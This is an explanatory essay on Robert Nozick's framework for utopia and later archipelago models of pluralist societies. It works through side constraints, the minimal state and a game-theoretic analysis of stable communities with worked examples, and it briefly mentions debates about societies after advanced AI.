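# Nozick's framework for utopia and archipelago models of pluralist futures

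## Disagreement about the good and Nozick's answer

The framework for utopia is a proposal in political philosophy about how people who disagree over what makes a good society could share one world. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) set it out in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He suggested that many communities could exist side by side, each with its own idea of the good life, and that people could join, leave and found them as they liked. Later writers proposed similar designs, usually called archipelago models, after the many islands in one sea. Since 2025 the idea has also come up in debates about what sort of society to aim for after advanced AI.

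A monk wants silence, fixed hours of prayer and no personal possessions, under an abbot whom everyone obeys. A communard also wants no private possessions, but wants the members to decide everything together as equals. A shopkeeper wants a market town where people own their houses and shops, trade as they please and otherwise leave each other alone. No single place can give all three what they want. A field there is either for sale or not, and either the abbot decides what to plant in it or the members vote. Much of what each person wants also depends on the neighbours. The monk gets no silence if the people next door run a fish stall. The three could compromise on a town with a Saturday market, some common land and a quiet quarter around the church. It might be a decent town, but none of them would choose it over the place they had in mind.

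The three hold different conceptions of the good. A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. It covers what to pursue and how much each thing counts when two conflict. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that people who share values but weigh them differently will rank communities differently. If they disagree about which community is best, any community they share will be a utopia for at most some of them. But Bader restricts the comparison to institutions, so two monks with opposite tastes in music can still have the same ideal monastery.

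Nozick's answer is to abandon the idea of one ideal community for everyone. The monk looks for others who want a monastery, the communard for others who want a commune, and the shopkeeper for others who want a town. One common institution, the framework, governs all these communities but prescribes no way of life. Under its rules, nobody may force or trick people into a community, keep them there when they want to leave, or impose one community's ideal on another. Nozick called such a world a meta-utopia because people in it pursue different utopias.

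People in this framework are free to choose among communities, but they may have very little freedom inside them. A monastery, for example, can forbid speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes a group that considers a strong welfare system essential and votes to tax itself heavily to fund one, and adds that quite illiberal communities seem possible too. Members' freedom therefore depends heavily on the exit right, their claim to leave without anyone forcibly holding them back.

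Nozick claimed that no single society would suit everyone. To support this, he asked his readers to describe one society that would be ideal for Beethoven, Wittgenstein, Henry Ford, Thoreau, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, among others. These are very unusual people, so the list gives little evidence of how much ordinary people differ. Bader reads the claim as an empirical one about people. If their preferences turned out to be uniform, a single community would serve them better than a varied collection.

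Nozick also argued from our ignorance of which society is best. He imagined cavemen sitting down to work out the best possible society for all time, and asked whether any of the reasons we smile at them also apply to us. This seems the stronger argument, because even if one way of life is best for everybody, we would still have to find out which one. It is less persuasive to someone who is sure they already know.

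### Rights as limits

People in different communities still need a rule about what they may do to each other, and most of Nozick's book is about that rule. The book starts from the claim that individuals have rights, which Nozick treated as side constraints. These are limits on what anyone may do to a person, rather than goals to be achieved as fully as possible.

Course notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can save ten innocent people from dying in a riot only by executing another innocent person. He has a strong reason to do it if his job is to minimise deaths, but he may not if that person's right is a side constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a sharper version, in which the harm on both sides is the same kind of wrong. A can stop W from murdering X, Y and Z only by killing B, who is innocent.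 Killing B would reduce the number of murders from three to one. On Nozick's view, A still may not do it, because the right not to be killed limits what A may do rather than requiring A to minimise murders. In optimisation terms, a goal is part of the quantity to maximise, while a side constraint removes options before the maximising starts.

Nozick's reason for this was that persons are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person gets the benefit. When society imposes a loss on one person so that others gain more, there is no larger being that bears the loss and enjoys the gain. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Nozick was arguing against, had made much the same complaint about utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total good. But Rawls concluded from it that the right principles are those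 people would agree to under suitable conditions.

The argument has a gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a utilitarian can hold that it is rational to reduce losses, whoever suffers them, without believing in any larger being. And even if no gain to others can make up for a loss to one person, it doesn't follow that imposing the loss wrongs that person. Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of the moral basis of rights, so a reader who doesn't already accept something like his starting point can reject the argument fairly easily.

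But many people do accept something like it, and for them rights can work as a veto condition, meaning that a future that violates them is unacceptable whatever else is good about it. Suppose a planner proposes a future in which everyone is healthy, rich and at peace, but which requires closing every monastery by force. If the monks' freedom is one good among others, the planner can try to show that the gains outweigh its loss, but if it is a veto condition, no gain in health or wealth makes the plan acceptable.

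Deriving vetoes from side constraints takes another step, because side constraints apply to actions and a veto applies to a whole future. One option is to count how a future comes about as part of that future. The philosopher William MacAskill does this in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, by defining an outcome as the whole history of a society. He notes that, on this definition, someone could hold that a future can't be close to the best if a dictator seized power to bring it about, even if the dictator then ruled kindly.

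A veto also can't rule out every future that contains a violation of rights, because some people will always murder and steal, so no futures would be left. It makes more sense to apply the veto to institutions, ruling out a future if its common rules permit or require treating people in ways that nobody may treat them, or if those rules came about through such treatment.

Nozick's own position had two weaknesses. He left open whether one might violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror", so a large enough disaster might override the veto. In his fourth chapter, he also allowed some crossings of a person's boundaries without consent, provided that the person gets due compensation. Under that rule, the planner could close the monasteries and pay the monks enough to leave them no worse off. But it is hard to imagine a sum that would do that, and Nozick required consent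 where due compensation isn't feasible, so the veto may survive. His seventh chapter, on property, treats rights more strictly, as a person's power to decide, which no payment can replace. The veto needs this stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds closer to the tone of the book as a whole.

People who agree that rights are vetoes can still disagree about which rights people have. The shopkeeper thinks that taking a shop by force violates the owner's rights, while the communard may think that fencing off land as private property was the original wrong. The framework can't be neutral between them, because it needs rules about who owns the land each community occupies.

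### The minimal state and the plan of the book

Nozick thought that only a minimal state was compatible with individual rights. This state has police, courts and an army to protect people against force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts, and it does nothing else. It doesn't make motorcyclists wear helmets or tax some people to pay for the health care or schooling of others. Readers of Nozick disagree about whether it taxes anyone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it taxes people to fund police, courts and defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it collects no taxes, despite some badly chosen wording in the book, and people buy its protection or go without. The difference has some practical importance for a world of many communities, because somebody has to pay to protect a member who wants to leave and has no money.

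Part I of the book defends the minimal state against anarchists, who say that every state violates rights. Nozick replies by describing how a state could arise without violating any. People with no government buy protection from private agencies. One agency, or a network of them, comes to dominate a territory. It forbids outsiders to punish its clients by unreliable methods, and it compensates those outsiders for the disadvantage by protecting them too. By then it is a minimal state, although nobody set out to found one. In Part II, Nozick argues that no more extensive state is legitimate. His best-known argument there is that a state that redistributes income to maintain a favoured pattern must keep taking the results of people's work, which makes it a part-owner of those people.

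The resulting state has few duties, and Nozick concedes in his preface that it may seem "pale and unexciting", hardly a goal worth fighting for. In Part III, a single chapter titled "A Framework for Utopia", he tries to show that the minimal state is inspiring after all. He argues that its structure is exactly what one can save from the utopian tradition.

Part III is also supposed to be a separate argument for the minimal state. Parts I and II argue from rights, while Part III starts from the wish for an ideal society and the claim that people differ and don't know what would suit them best, and isn't supposed to use rights as a premise. The order of writing fits this, since Nozick presented chapter 10 at a symposium on utopianism in 1969 and wrote the other nine chapters in 1971–72. Bader observes that if the two arguments are independent, rejecting Nozick's theory of rights isn't enough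 to defeat his case. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) goes further and calls the discussion of utopia interesting whatever one thinks of the minimal state. Bader concludes that the arguments in Part III establish some important things, but not what Nozick wanted them to establish.

It isn't obvious that the separation holds. The framework restrains utopians who want to force everyone into their own kind of community, whom Nozick called imperialists. The natural reason to restrain them is that they would violate other people's rights, but Part III was meant to do without that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coercion cuts short the process by which people find out what suits them, so a utopian who recognizes how little anyone knows has no good reason to want it. This works against an imperialist who admits to being unsure, but against a confident one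 the framework seems to need rights again, or at least an agreement among everyone else to defend themselves.

### Later versions

*The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, describes a society of many associations based on toleration. Curtis Yarvin's Patchwork (2008) is a world of small sovereign states run like companies. The blogger Scott Alexander described his Archipelago in 2014. MacAskill wrote about a "morally exploratory world" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His 2026 essay for Forethought mentions Nozick's meta-utopia as one possible version of viatopia, his word for a society on track for a near-best future. He calls Alexander's idea and his own similar to Nozick's, without saying whether one influenced another. One difference is that MacAskill expects free choice to let the best societies win out over time, while Nozick's communities could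 go on differing forever.

### What the proposal depends on

All of these designs assume that communities worth living in can last while their members are free to leave. A commune may train good carpenters and then lose them to a market town where they earn more. Nozick judges a community by whether it is stable, meaning that no member can imagine another community that they would rather belong to and that they believe would last. It is an open question whether any community would pass this test.

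People with a formal right to leave a community may not have an effective one. A sixty-year-old monk, for example, may be free to go but have no savings, trade or family outside the monastery. Bader sees this as a difficulty for the whole approach, because a community whose members stay because moving would be too hard looks just as settled as one whose members have found their utopia.

If the abbot of a monastery locks the gate to stop members leaving, someone has to make him open it. Anyone who can enforce the right to leave in every community in the world has a good deal of power over all of them, and could use it for other purposes.

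Finally, even if all of this works, some people will not like the result. The shopkeeper is probably content for monks and communards to live as they please elsewhere, but the communard may not be content if she wanted a society without private property and gets only a village without it. In a 1978 essay, Nozick took Israel as a fair test of demand for communal life, because people there could choose whether to live in a kibbutz, and about six percent of adults had done so. He suspected that socialists, seeing so few people choose their ideal, are tempted to impose it on everyone. His reply to the imperialist was that you can't satisfy everyone, especially people who will be dissatisfied unless someone else is dissatisfied too. This is a fair reply to someone who simply wants to rule, but a weaker one to someone who objects that children in a particular community are growing up without any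 idea that they could leave it.

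## The model of imagined worlds and stable communities

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which moving costs nothing and people can have any neighbours they like. You imagine a world, and it comes into existence with you in it. It may leave out people who are now alive and include people who never lived. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power as you, and can either stay or imagine another world and move there. You may not like what remains once they have gone, and in that case you can abandon your own world and imagine a new one. (By "rational" Nozick means having whatever properties give human beings their full rights. He doesn't say which properties those are.)

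Suppose the monk imagines a monastery with twelve brothers. Five of them find the night prayers too long, so they imagine a monastery with shorter ones and leave. The monk can't keep up the round of prayers with only seven, so he leaves as well and imagines a different twelve. This could go on forever. Nozick asks whether this process ever leads to a world that everyone chooses to stay in, and what such worlds would have in common.

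Nozick calls a world an association if all its rational inhabitants may leave it for any other world they can imagine whose inhabitants have the same freedom. If some of them may not leave for some of the associations they can imagine, the world is an "east-berlin", named after East Berlin, where the government built a wall in 1961 to stop people leaving. An east-berlin can be pleasant and hold back very few people, as in a world of contented people with one prisoner.

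Like a community, an association is stable if no member can imagine a better one that they believe would also be stable. By Bader's test, a world is utopian if and only if it is stable. The test is attractive because no outsider has to say what a good life is; the inhabitants judge by their own standards. A stable world can also change, Bader points out, because stability depends on what the inhabitants want at the time and on their circumstances. When monks grow old and want less fasting, for example, a monastery with different rules becomes the stable one.

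### Limits on what one may imagine

The model described so far has a loophole. You could imagine a world of people whose greatest wish is to be your slaves. They would be free to leave but wouldn't want to, so the world would be stable.

Nozick closes the loophole by restricting what you may imagine. Your description of a world must not logically imply that any inhabitant most wants to live in it, or most wants to live with a certain person and do whatever that person says. The same applies to second and third choices. But someone who knows enough psychology could get around this by giving the inhabitants a childhood that produces the desired wants. So Nozick also forbids descriptions of circumstances that you know would cause such wants. He doesn't need to forbid causes you don't know about, because you can't exploit them. He bans any further loophole when somebody thinks of it, which works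 only if the number of loopholes is finite.

This is rather untidy, and Bader suggests generating the populations at random instead, so that nobody can rig them. That would be simpler, although someone who wanted to live among cellists might have to try many worlds. Either way, the model excludes raising children to want the life their parents chose, which real communities do all the time.

The restrictions allow you to imagine people who accept a general principle, even one that suits you. If everyone in a world believed in dividing the product equally, for example, they would divide it equally. Everyone might instead believe that the eldest should have everything, which would benefit you if you were the eldest. The agreement has to be unanimous, because anyone who preferred another principle would move to a world of people who shared that preference. Nozick concedes that some of these principles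 might be atrocious. A stable world is one that its members accept, but they may still treat each other badly.

### What a member can receive

You can't be the absolute monarch of a stable association and live off everyone else's work. The others would be better off in a world with all of them but without you, so they would go there. The same argument applies to any number of exploiters. Nozick generalises it to say that a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would each be better off in an association of their own.

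Nozick then points out that when the others decide whether to leave you, they compare life with you to life without you, just as they would if they already lived together without you and you applied to join on the same terms. No association would admit you if you took more from its members than you gave them, so no stable association gives you more than you contribute.

Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how they might divide it, makes this argument precise. Let N be the set of all members, let v(S) be the total value that a group S could make by itself, and let x_i be what member i receives. A division of v(N) is in the core if no group could leave and give each of its members more. Now consider everyone except member i. By themselves they could make v(N without i), so in a core division they must already have at least that much between them. What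 remains for i is therefore limited:

x_i ≤ v(N) − v(N without i)

The right-hand side is i's marginal contribution, the difference that i's presence makes to the total.

Nozick gives no numerical examples, but a small one shows how much a community's stability depends on the numbers. Three farmers make 12 baskets of food a week if they work together and nothing if they work alone. Suppose that any two of them could make 8. Each farmer then adds 12 − 8 = 4 baskets, and none of them can have more than that. If one took 5, the other two would have only 7 between them and could make 8 by themselves. The only way to hand out all 12 baskets is therefore to give each farmer 4. This division is stable because any two farmers already have 8 between them and would gain nothing by leaving.

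Suppose instead that any two farmers could make 9 baskets. Each farmer then adds only 3 to the farm's 12, and giving anyone more than 3 would leave the other two with less than the 9 they could make on their own. The farm can therefore hand out at most 9 baskets without giving any pair a reason to leave, but it has 12 to divide. No division of the 12 is in the core, because the two farmers with the smallest shares get at most 8 between them and could leave to make 9. Say that farmers 1 and 2 leave and take 4.5 each. Farmer 3, who now has nothing, offers farmer 2 a share of 5 and keeps 4. Farmer 1 then offers farmer 3 a share of 5 and keeps 4. Farmer 2 can make the same offer to farmer 1, and so on without end. At every stage the pair makes 3 baskets fewer than all three would have made together.

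| Any two can make | Most that one farmer can receive | Three such shares add up to | Divisions of 12 in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | many, including (4, 4, 4) and (6, 3, 3) |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | only (4, 4, 4) |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | none |

Nozick argued that each person in a stable association receives their full marginal contribution and no more, unless the members all accept some other principle or give away part of their shares. If one association offers you less than it would gain from you, another that would gain just as much can offer a little more, and a third can outbid the second. The associations can't collude to keep your share down, because you can always imagine another bidder. He compared this to firms competing for a worker.

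The case in which any two farmers can make 6 counts against this stronger claim. Each farmer adds 6 to the total, so giving everyone the full amount they add would take 18 baskets, and there are only 12. The bidding argument fails because the bidders are free to leave too. Two strangers who make 6 alone could offer you 6 to join them, but they would be left with 3 each, and they can imagine a farm that divides its 12 baskets equally. Nozick did say that his argument was intuitive rather than formal. He also warned that the economists' theorems about the core don't apply directly to his model, which is more complicated than theirs. The upper limit still holds, and the political point about exploitation depends only on that limit.

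The limit is also less harsh than it may look, because it applies to what you take, meaning what others give up to have you. Nozick distinguishes this from what you get, the value to you of being there, which can be much larger. A retired teacher who sits in the town square every afternoon takes almost nothing from her neighbours, and she may value those afternoons more than anything she owns. This makes stable associations more likely, since people won't leave good company merely because others elsewhere would value them more. Nozick says nobody would choose to be a queen bee, adored by inferiors who couldn't do without them.

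Nozick describes a stable association as a collection of people with different talents, each of whom delights in the others. This description depends on his assumption that people prefer to live among their equals and enjoy variety. A monk, for example, may instead want brothers who are as much like him as possible.

Someone whose presence is worth nothing to anybody is in a worse position, because they have no claim to anything in particular. Contribution includes company and affection, so parents who love their baby will want it in their world even though it does no work. Members can also make gifts, and those who believe in equal shares will give an equal share to anyone they admit. In the model, a person whom nobody wants can imagine companions who believe in sharing.

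### A definition that refers to itself

Nozick was not sure that any stable worlds exist. If what you receive depends on how much your companions value you, you will imagine the most appreciative companions you can, and so will everyone else. A group would last only if its members valued each person in it more than any other possible group would. There may be few such groups, and there may not be one for everybody.

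He therefore relaxed the requirement so that a rival group counts only if it would itself be stable. A monk may imagine a monastery where everyone adores him, but this doesn't make his present one unstable if he knows his admirers would soon leave.

In the farming case where any two can make 9, this changes the outcome. Suppose everyone regards a pair that splits its 9 baskets evenly as stable, and every other arrangement as unstable. These labels are consistent. Members of an even pair get 4.5 each, and no other arrangement labelled stable would give them more. In every other arrangement, somebody gets less than 4.5 and could imagine an even pair. So when farmer 3 offers farmer 2 a share of 5, farmer 2 refuses, because farmer 3 would be left with 4 and would probably be the next to leave. The core, by contrast, rules out any arrangement that some group would gain by leaving, however briefly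 the gain would last.

But this definition of "stable" uses the word itself, which Nozick admitted was unsatisfactory. He considered calling a group stable if it will last and nobody will emigrate from it, but thought this was too loosely connected to any theory to prove, for instance, that stable groups exist. He remarked that game theorists had faced similar problems with only partial success, and did not pursue the problem further.

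Bader thinks the circularity is harmless. On his account, a world is stable if its members can imagine nothing better, or if they believe that everything better is unstable. A better world is unstable if a still better one is stable, the same two conditions then apply to that one, and so on. The definition expands into a chain of conditions, which Bader accepts may be too long to write down. He adds that stable worlds can exist only if the ranking of worlds has an upper bound.

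Nozick's example shows what happens without a bound. Suppose that, above a certain size, a community of n members makes n² units of value and shares them equally. Ten members make 100 and get 10 each, while eleven make 121 and get 11 each, so everyone wants to move to a larger community. The circular definition of stability then leads to a contradiction whether or not any size is stable. If no size were stable, nobody could imagine a stable alternative, so every size would be stable. If some size were stable, every larger size would have to be unstable, but the next size up could be unstable only if a still larger one were stable.

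Bader's bound excludes this example. The following test, which comes from neither Nozick nor Bader, suggests that the bound isn't enough. Three people can live only with each other or alone, and they rank the possibilities like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with 2 | with 3 | all three together | alone |
| 2 | with 3 | with 1 | all three together | alone |
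| 3 | with 1 | with 2 | all three together | alone |

Assume everyone has correct beliefs about which groups are stable. In the pair {1,2}, person 1 has her first choice, so only person 2 could want to leave, and only for {2,3}. So {1,2} is stable exactly when {2,3} is unstable. By the same reasoning, {2,3} is stable exactly when {1,3} is unstable, and {1,3} is stable exactly when {1,2} is unstable.

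Suppose {1,2} is stable. Then {2,3} is unstable, so {1,3} is stable, which makes {1,2} unstable. Suppose instead that {1,2} is unstable. Then {2,3} is stable, so {1,3} is unstable, which makes {1,2} stable. So no labeling of the three pairs is consistent.

Bader's chain doesn't specify who judges one world to be better than another. Here the judge changes at every step, from person 2 to person 3 to person 1, and after three steps the chain returns to the pair it started from, with the opposite verdict. The lack of an upper bound isn't the problem, since each person's ranking has a top. If one person did all the judging, the chain would end at that person's favourite.

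One way out is to drop the assumption that beliefs are correct, since Nozick's definition depends only on what members believe. If person 2 thinks that person 3 would soon leave her, she stays with person 1, and {1,2} is stable. If all three are equally pessimistic, all three pairs are stable, and each person is wrong about the pair they would have preferred. A community could then count as a utopia because its members underrate the alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of the best of all possible worlds.

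Another option is to remove the word "stable" from the definition and call a world stable if no member can imagine a better one, whether or not that better world is stable. This is at least consistent, and it makes all three pairs unstable. But it restores the requirement that Nozick was trying to relax, because a monastery would be unstable if even one monk could imagine a better one full of his admirers.

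The choice of definition matters even in a world of only two monks. One wants silence at meals and the other wants to read aloud, but each would rather eat together under the other's rule than eat alone. Under the core, both arrangements are stable, since neither monk can change the rule without the other's agreement. Under the strict definition, neither is stable, because one monk can always imagine something better. Under the circular definition, exactly one is stable, but nothing about the monks determines which.

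### When a stable division into groups exists

For most purposes the core seems the best of these definitions, because one can check it without first knowing what else is stable. It also works in what economists call a hedonic game, where there is nothing to divide and people care only about whom they live with. Each person ranks the groups they might belong to, and a division of everyone into groups is core-stable if no set of people would all rather form their own group than stay where they are.

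The three people in the table have no core-stable division. If 1 and 2 live together, 2 and 3 would both rather live with each other, and the other two pairs break up in the same way. If all three live together, any two of them would rather leave as a pair. But none of them would rather live alone, so the household of three would last if people could leave only one at a time. So whether a community lasts can depend on whether its members can arrange to leave together.

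Sönmez, Banerjee and Konishi (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, looked for conditions that would guarantee a core-stable outcome. They found that some natural conditions don't, such as people caring only about the size of their group, or each person assigning a value to every other person and judging a group by the sum of those values. Adding further strong conditions to either one still doesn't guarantee stability.

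The top-coalition property guarantees that a stable division into communities exists. Within a set of people, a group is a top coalition if every member likes it at least as much as any other group they could form from that set. The property holds if every set of people contains a top coalition.

This works because we can form the groups one at a time. We find a top coalition among everyone, settle its members together, and repeat with the people who remain until everyone has a place. Nobody in the first group has a reason to leave. People in any later group could do better only with someone from an earlier group, who has no reason to join them. The example in the table fails at the first step because each person's favourite partner prefers somebody else.

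*(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (2025) traces this result to an earlier one by Farrell and Scotchmer, for games in which all members of a group get the same value from it. The group with the highest value is then the first choice of everyone in it. Nozick's n² community is an example if the number of people is limited. If the formula holds at every size, the stable outcome is a single community containing everybody, so stability alone doesn't produce many communities.

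In social terms, the property requires that some group of people most want to live with one another, and that each time a group settles, the same is true of some group among those who remain. A world of monks, communards and shopkeepers could satisfy it if the members of each group most want to live with one another. The framework's supporters usually have this world in mind, but a strict pecking order is just as stable, and much less attractive. Suppose that every house holds two people and that everyone agrees about who is the best company. The two most popular people choose each other, then the next two, and so on down to the two whom everyone else avoids.

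The property is sufficient but not necessary, so a society without it might still have a stable division. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also studied conditions that guarantee a stable division. Finding out whether a particular society has one can be very hard. According to *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012), the economist Ballester proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Even the rankings soon become unmanageable, since each person in a population of thirty has more than 500 million possible groups to rank. This gives some support to Nozick's view that people should find their communities by trying them out, though trial and error isn't guaranteed to succeed either.

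A stable division also doesn't have to suit everyone. If we change the table only so that person 2 prefers living with 1 to living with 3, then persons 1 and 2 are each other's first choice and settle together, leaving person 3 alone. This division is core-stable. It also passes Nozick's circular test, because although person 3 would prefer any other group, each of those groups includes someone who would leave to form the pair {1,2}. So by Bader's equivalence, person 3 lives in a utopia, even though being alone is person 3's last choice. No one forces person 3 to stay alone, and moving would be effortless.

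Bader could reply that he compares only institutions, and that person 3's complaint is about companions. But institutions need people, and a communard is in the same position as person 3 if everyone who might have joined her commune prefers to live in the market town. In the model, she can imagine other communards who would rather live with her than anywhere else.

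## From the model to the minimal state

Outside the model, the communard has to find her companions among people who already exist. If too few of them want a commune, and she can't persuade others, she goes without. This is one of four ways Nozick says the actual world differs from his thought experiment. In the model, communities affect each other only by attracting each other's members, but actual communities also have disputes, and some need to defend themselves. Finding out what other communities are like takes effort, and moving to one costs money. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, so somebody has to protect freedom of movement.

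What remains is the framework. Nozick called it the model's "pale projection" and asked whether it is the best we can do.

### What staying proves

In the model, moving has no drawbacks, so if a monk stays in his monastery, he can't think of anything better that he believes would last. Once moving has drawbacks, we can conclude much less from his staying. Suppose life in the monastery is worth 10 to him, life in the market town would be worth 14, and the drawbacks of moving amount to 6. He stays, because 14 − 6 is less than 10. We can conclude only that no alternative he knows of is better than the monastery by more than 6.

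Bader describes several other ways a community can last without being anyone's utopia. In a monastery, the abbot may lock the gate. Ten monks may want to found a new monastery together, but each waits for the others to go first. A monk may wrongly believe that the commune down the valley is about to collapse, or he may have decided years ago that he ought to leave but never done so. Bader therefore counts an actual community as a utopia only if it would be stable without coercion or moving costs. Since moving always has some cost, we can't check this by counting departures and would have to know what the members would do without coercion or those costs.

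Nozick also warns that if we can't meet all the conditions of the model, it may be a mistake to meet as many as we can. An arrangement close to the model may be worse than one quite unlike it. Suppose the young can leave a village easily and the old can't. Making it even easier for the young to leave might empty the village of them and leave the old worse off. Nozick therefore claims only to make a case for the framework, not to prove that it is better than arrangements less like the model.

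Part of his case is that the number of communities will be limited, so many people will have to settle for whichever comes closest to what they want. But they have to settle because people disagree. If everyone agreed with the communard, she could easily fill a commune. Where people disagree, a single kind of community would suit most of them even less.

### Reasons for having many communities

Nozick thought it would be disconcerting if only one argument led to utopia, so he offered three. One starts from the differences between people. It requires that the best lives for different people be so unlike each other that no one kind of community is best for all of them. Nozick recognised that it isn't enough for different people to have different best lives, because a monk and a shopkeeper might both do best in the same kind of community, such as a large city with monasteries, markets and communal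 houses. The argument would also work if, for each person, many very different lives tied for best, and no single community were best for every combination of those lives that people might choose.

As evidence, Nozick points out that utopian authors disagree about as much as Moses and Henry Ford would, and that none of them imagines a society where everyone leads exactly the same life. He asks why the reasons for that variety don't also count against having only one kind of community. A defender of the city can reply that a city already provides the variety. Nozick's position is stronger on questions a city must settle for everybody at once. Parents in the same city can bring up their children strictly or permissively, but the city can't both allow and forbid private ownership of land unless different districts follow different rules, in which case the districts are already communities in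 something like his sense.

Nozick also argues that nobody can have everything they value at once. Even people who value both security and adventure will disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. He sees little reason to expect everyone to accept the same trade-offs, so he wants many communities, each with a slightly different mix. He expects opponents to call this the "smorgasbord conception of utopia", and suspects they would prefer a town with one restaurant and one item on the menu.

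His remaining argument is for readers whom the other two haven't persuaded, and it starts from our ignorance of which society is best. Even if there is a single best society, somebody has to find out what it is like.

### Design devices and filter devices

Nozick distinguishes two ways of finding out what the best society is, design devices and filter devices. A design device produces one thing, or a description of it, without needing to produce others of the same kind. In politics, this means that some people work out what the best society is and then build everything on that plan. A filter device starts with many candidates and eliminates most of them, so the result depends on which candidates go in and what the filter rejects.

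Filters are useful to people who don't know exactly what they want. People who can't describe the ideal society may still know some things they don't want in it, which is enough to start rejecting candidates, just as someone who could never plan a good novel can still stop reading a bad one. Nozick thinks societies are particularly unsuited to design because people are complicated and their relations with each other are even more so. He doubts that anyone could be confident a blueprint would work, even if a genius had come up with the right one.

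The filter in Nozick's framework is people's freedom to leave. People try out communities and leave or slightly change the ones they don't like. Some communities will empty, some will struggle on or split, and others will grow, and people elsewhere will copy them. Anyone may still design a new community and try to persuade others to join. But people have to live in it to find out whether the design works, and Nozick explicitly rules out computer simulation as a substitute.

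The results could improve over time for two reasons. The candidates get better because founders can start from communities that have already lasted, and the filter gets stricter because people who have seen better places stop accepting what they used to. Nozick compares the process to biological evolution but says it has one advantage over evolution, because people keep records and can revive a kind of community that failed earlier if new conditions seem to suit it. If everyone ends up choosing the same kind of community, the framework will contain only that kind.

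In a footnote, Nozick applied the same idea to genetic engineering. Biologists worried about which types of person to produce and who would decide. He suggested a "genetic supermarket", in which prospective parents would choose within certain moral limits, so that no central decision would determine what future people are like.

This filter removes communities that people dislike and are able to leave. A harsh community survives if leaving it is hard enough, and a good one may fail because it looks unattractive to newcomers. The difficulty of moving therefore makes survival poor evidence of a community's quality, just as it made stability poor evidence of contentment. How much this matters depends on how people choose among communities, and Nozick offers no evidence about that. He also claims, without argument, that the framework is the best way to convince large numbers of people that a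 society is the best one and to keep such a society stable.

Nozick also admits that other filters are possible, which leaves room for a state that does more than protect people. Bader points out that people may be too reluctant to try new things, in which case a state that paid them to experiment might find the best society sooner. Nozick's framework allows experiments but does not require them. Bader also thinks that readers have made too much of the filter argument. Nozick did not believe in a single best society. He introduces the argument with the words "Suppose (falsely)" and uses it to answer people who do believe in one.

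### What a community may do and a nation may not

Communities inside the framework may be quite illiberal, and Nozick thought it possible that none of them would choose to be libertarian. A kibbutz, for example, may make its members share their income equally and refuse to let anyone opt out while remaining a member. Nozick argues earlier in the book that a nation may not do this to its citizens, so he has to explain why a kibbutz may.

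Nozick rejects some easy answers. The difficulty of administering exceptions in a small community doesn't explain the difference, because a kibbutz that could arrange them at little cost, with the dissenter paying, would still be free to refuse. Nor does the fact that a dissenter has many other communities to choose from and few other nations. If nearly everyone wanted to live in communist communities and no other kind could survive, a lone dissenter would have no real choice except to share like everyone else. On Nozick's view, the others still wouldn't violate the dissenter's rights, because nobody has a right to other people's help in living differently.

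Nozick's own answer is that members of a community meet face to face. Citizens of a nation may be unhappy that nonconformists exist, but they don't have to deal with them. In a small community, nobody can avoid them, and they affect how everyone else lives from day to day. The members of a community can also own its land jointly and set the rules for using it, whereas the citizens of a nation don't jointly own its land.

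The face-to-face test seems too vague to separate communities from nations. A village of two hundred passes it and a country of fifty million fails it, but many communities in an archipelago would be somewhere in between. Ownership gives a clearer answer, but it makes the contrast with nations depend on who happens to own what. Nozick sees that if all the landowners in a country agreed that nobody could live there without giving a share of their income to the poor, the effect would be the same as a law. He replies that such an agreement would collapse because some owners would find it profitable to break ranks. This prediction would not apply to a country with only one landowner.

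Nozick leaves open what the majority may ban in a village where the land has many owners and the streets are public. He asks whether it may ban nudity in the streets, or hand-holding by mixed-race couples. If it may ban whatever it finds offensive, he asks, could it also require everyone to wear a badge proving that they have given to the needy, because it finds the sight of people without badges offensive? He says that he doesn't see his way through these questions.

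Communities can also change after people join. It is reasonable to tell people not to join a community if they don't like its rules, but much harsher to tell them to leave after thirty years, when all their friends are there. As Nozick remarks, friends of liberty never thought that the existence of America excused the practices of tsarist Russia. He considers requiring communities to compensate members who object to a change, but decides that no such law is necessary because people can put the same terms into their contract when they join. This works for adults who join with good advice, but not for people born in a community, who never had a contract to negotiate.

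### Utopians who want everyone to join

How much support the framework could win depends on what utopians want from other people, and Nozick divides them into three kinds. An existential utopian who favors communes is happy as long as she and anyone else who wants to can live in one, so she can support the framework wholeheartedly. A missionary hopes that everybody will eventually live in communes but would only ever try to persuade them. She can support the framework too, since she wants converts who join freely, though she won't especially admire the variety. An imperialist is willing to force everybody to live in communes, and she will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with her.

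Nozick thinks that even many imperialists should accept the framework eventually. Most utopians believe that good and rational people would freely choose their kind of society, so they should not object to free choice once people have become good and rational. The exception is someone who believes that a certain society is best even for corrupt people, that corrupt people will never choose it, and that we cannot be made less corrupt. Such a person would have to impose it forever. Nozick replies that people who want to impose a society are obviously fallible themselves, so few others will trust them with the necessary power. He also agrees with Tocqueville that people develop the virtues of free people only by being free.

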